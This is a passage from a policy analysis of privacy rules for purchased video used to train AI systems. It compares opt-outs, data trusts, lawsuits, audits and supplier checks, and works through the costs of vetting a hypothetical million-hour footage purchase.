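Most people will never send a deletion request to each company that might have recorded them, but a collective opt-out lets them refuse with a single request. California's deletion platform passes one person's request to every registered data broker, and under AB 883, brokers will have to check the platform every 30 days instead of every 45. WilmerHale also reports that SB 923 will let Californians ask a business to delete information it collected about them, not only what it collected from them directly.

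SB 923 matters for purchased footage because a lab that buys a video never deals with the people in it. But a broker can match a request only to details it holds, such as a name or email address, and it usually has neither for a stranger in a video. Opt-outs based on places are again more practical for bystanders. A hospital or housing association could register its address once, and suppliers would have to discard anything recorded there.

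A data trust is an independent body that manages recordings on behalf of the people in them. It could license footage, set a deletion date and negotiate the price. In the best-known attempt to use one for sensors in public places, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to control data from a planned district in Toronto. It dropped the idea in 2019 after criticism and abandoned the whole project in 2020.

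A trust could suit paid contributors, who can join and vote, but it is much harder to say who would represent everyone who might walk through a café. If a trust can license pictures of people who never joined it, it becomes one more party consenting on their behalf. A sensible limit would let the trust refuse on behalf of bystanders but not agree for them.

### Private lawsuits

Lawsuits don't require a new agency, and a court can order a company to hand over evidence that it would not publish voluntarily. But lawsuits come after the harm, and bystanders would have the same trouble as the Wi-Fi plaintiffs in proving that they are in the data. If the data was bought confidentially, they may not even know which company to sue.

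The usual remedy is to let organisations sue on behalf of a group, as in the Dutch case over Meta's glasses. Legislatures could also require developers to keep provenance records and let courts hold missing records against them. Labs that buy data can bring a simpler lawsuit. If the contract guarantees that contributors agreed to be recorded, a lab can sue a broker who lied, and brokers who expect this will probably check their subcontractors more carefully.

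### The case against new rules

Any rule that makes collection harder helps companies that have already collected data. Google, for example, already has its Street View archive. At its October rate, Figure's Index would gather about 85 million hours in the two years a new law might take to pass. A start-up starting under stricter rules might never catch up. Fixed costs also favor established companies, and Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford expensive assurance.

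This is the most serious objection, and it should shape the rules. The rules should cover old archives whenever a company uses them to train a new model, so that companies that started early are not exempt. Small purchases should need fewer checks. A supplier could also pay for one audit of its footage and show it to every customer, which would spread the cost. Early collectors would still have some advantage, because they recorded when it was cheaper.

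Rules could also delay useful robots. If a regulator takes 14 weeks to review a plan, a machine that helps disabled people dress may reach them three months later. This is a real loss, but a lab can often use the time to film staged scenes with people who have agreed, and the delay occurs only once per programme, however many clips it collects.

Another worry is that strict countries will fall behind. JD.com plans to collect ten million hours in China, and American or European labs that must reject a fifth of the footage on offer will have less to train on. Rules on the sale or use of a model are fairer than rules based on where footage is recorded, because they apply equally to a Chinese developer that wants European customers. They don't help when a foreign developer sells only at home. How far strict countries would fall behind depends on how much models gain from additional footage, and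 buyers already say that variety matters more than the number of hours.

Voluntary commitments avoid most of these drawbacks, and companies can agree on them quickly. The accord's signatories set deadlines a little over two months after signing, whereas enforcement of the EU's summary duty began two years after the AI Act entered into force. In the United States, the FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, so a voluntary commitment can become legally enforceable if it is specific enough.

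Google had an internal rule that would have brought the payload code to its lawyers, but the rule failed because an engineer did not send one document. Johannes Caspar, the Hamburg commissioner, concluded that Google's internal control mechanisms had seriously failed, as Ward and Van den Bulck report. The managers had no plan to break the law, so a promise of good behaviour would not have helped. Voluntary standards are worth adopting now, as long as someone outside the company can check them.

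### Buying a million hours of video

Suppose a lab wants to teach its next general-purpose model how people do household and café work. A broker offers one million hours of first-person video for $20 million. The broker used three subcontractors and 40,000 contributors in eight countries, including India and Spain. The contract forbids each side from naming the other.

The GDPR covers the Spanish recordings, so the lab needs a legal ground and probably an impact assessment. If it sells the model in the EU, it must also publish a summary, which need only describe the dataset in general terms. If the model is available to Californians, AB 2013 would require the lab to disclose that it bought data and give some indication of the source. The accord adds nothing to these requirements. A customer filmed in a Madrid café could read all the public documents and learn only that the lab bought some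 video.

The lab could find out far more for itself. The costs below are rough assumptions.

| Check | Cost | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment based on a list of fields | $150,000 | Sound or location data that the lab has no use for | Fields that the broker doesn't mention |
| Comparison of provenance records for every clip | $50,000 | Clips with no known contributor, or recorded before the contributor agreed | Convincing forgeries |
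| Automated search of one frame per second | $60,000 | Visible faces, children, bathrooms and bank cards | Whatever the detectors overlook |
| Human review of 3,000 random clips | $10,000 | How well the broker's blurring works | Rare problems |
| Interviews with 100 contributors | $30,000 | People who didn't know the purpose or couldn't refuse | What bystanders think |
| Independent audit | $300,000 | Whether the lab did all this properly | Anything outside the auditor's scope |

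The total is $600,000, or 3% of the purchase price. Computing is a small part of it. Sampling one frame per second from a million hours of video gives 3.6 billion frames. If a processor can check 500 frames a second, the search takes 2,000 processor-hours, which would cost $6,000 at $3 an hour. The table includes ten times that amount to cover decoding the video and running several detectors.

The samples support only limited conclusions. If reviewers find no unblurred face in 3,000 clips, up to 0.1% of the clips could still contain one, which is about 1,000 hours of footage. Interviewing more contributors makes the results much more informative. If 3% of contributors had never been told what the recordings were for, 20 random interviews would miss all of them more than half the time, and 100 would do so only about 5% of the time. Interviewing 100 people across three subcontractors would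 still take only a couple of weeks.

The lab can reduce its risk further by buying in stages. It could pay $200,000 for the first 10,000 hours, run every check on those, and commit to the rest only if the results are good. The contract should let the lab give the broker's name to regulators and to any contributor entitled to it. It should also require the broker to keep the separate log of times and places that a bystander would need in order to object.

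Suppose the interviews show that one subcontractor, which supplied 15% of the hours, filmed garment workers without telling them why. The lab can refuse those 150,000 hours and keep $3 million. If it learned this after training, it might have to repeat a run costing $100 million. Even if the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million, which is more than all the checks cost. A careful lab therefore has a financial reason to check only if it believes that somebody might otherwise find out.

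A start-up buying 10,000 hours of footage could not justify the same programme, which would cost three times as much as the footage. It could instead rely on the supplier's shared audit, run the automated search for a few hundred dollars, and interview 20 people.

### Which mechanisms to combine

| Mechanism | Acts before collection? | Reaches purchased data? | Protects bystanders who never learn of it? | Can outsiders verify it? |
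|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment with consultation | Yes, if the lab records or orders the footage | Only before the lab uses it | Yes, if the regulator insists | Only the regulator |
| Registration or permit | Yes | Yes, if suppliers must name their buyers | Partly, by showing regulators where to look | Yes, through inspections |
| Supplier checks and provenance records | Only for footage made to order | Yes | Partly | Only with an audit |
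| Public summary | No | Very little in the EU, more in California | No | Hardly |
| Independent audit | No | Yes, if the scope includes it | Yes, if the auditor examines the footage | Yes |
| Category ban | Yes | Yes, if it covers use as well as recording | Yes | Only with inspections |
| Collective opt-out or data trust | Sometimes | Only if buyers must honour it | Yes for places, rarely for individuals | Partly |
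| Private lawsuit | No | Yes, if people can identify the buyer | Rarely | Yes, through court evidence |
| White House accord | No | No | No | Auditors assess only controls on models |

The evidence best supports combining supplier checks with audits of the footage itself. Supplier checks cover the purchases that other mechanisms miss, and an outside auditor can find problems that the lab and its broker have overlooked or concealed. The Canadian and British investigations of Google provide good evidence for examining the data directly. The case for supplier checks relies more on reasoning from Karur and Clarifai, because no regulator has yet required such checks for training footage.

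Both come too late to change how people are recorded, so large programmes also need an impact assessment based on the list of fields, with automatic consultation above a set size. Regulators could use a confidential register of suppliers and buyers to decide whom to inspect. The two narrow bans would protect bystanders from the worst uses even if every other check failed. Public summaries and lawsuits are useful, but neither should be the main protection for people who don't know that anyone filmed them. General permits and data trusts can wait until someone has shown that they work on a smaller scale.

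The accord's signatories could start without a new law by including purchased data in the standards due on 31 January and having their new auditors trace a random sample of clips. Legislators most urgently need to require large suppliers to tell regulators who buys their footage, because regulators can't inspect purchases they don't know about.
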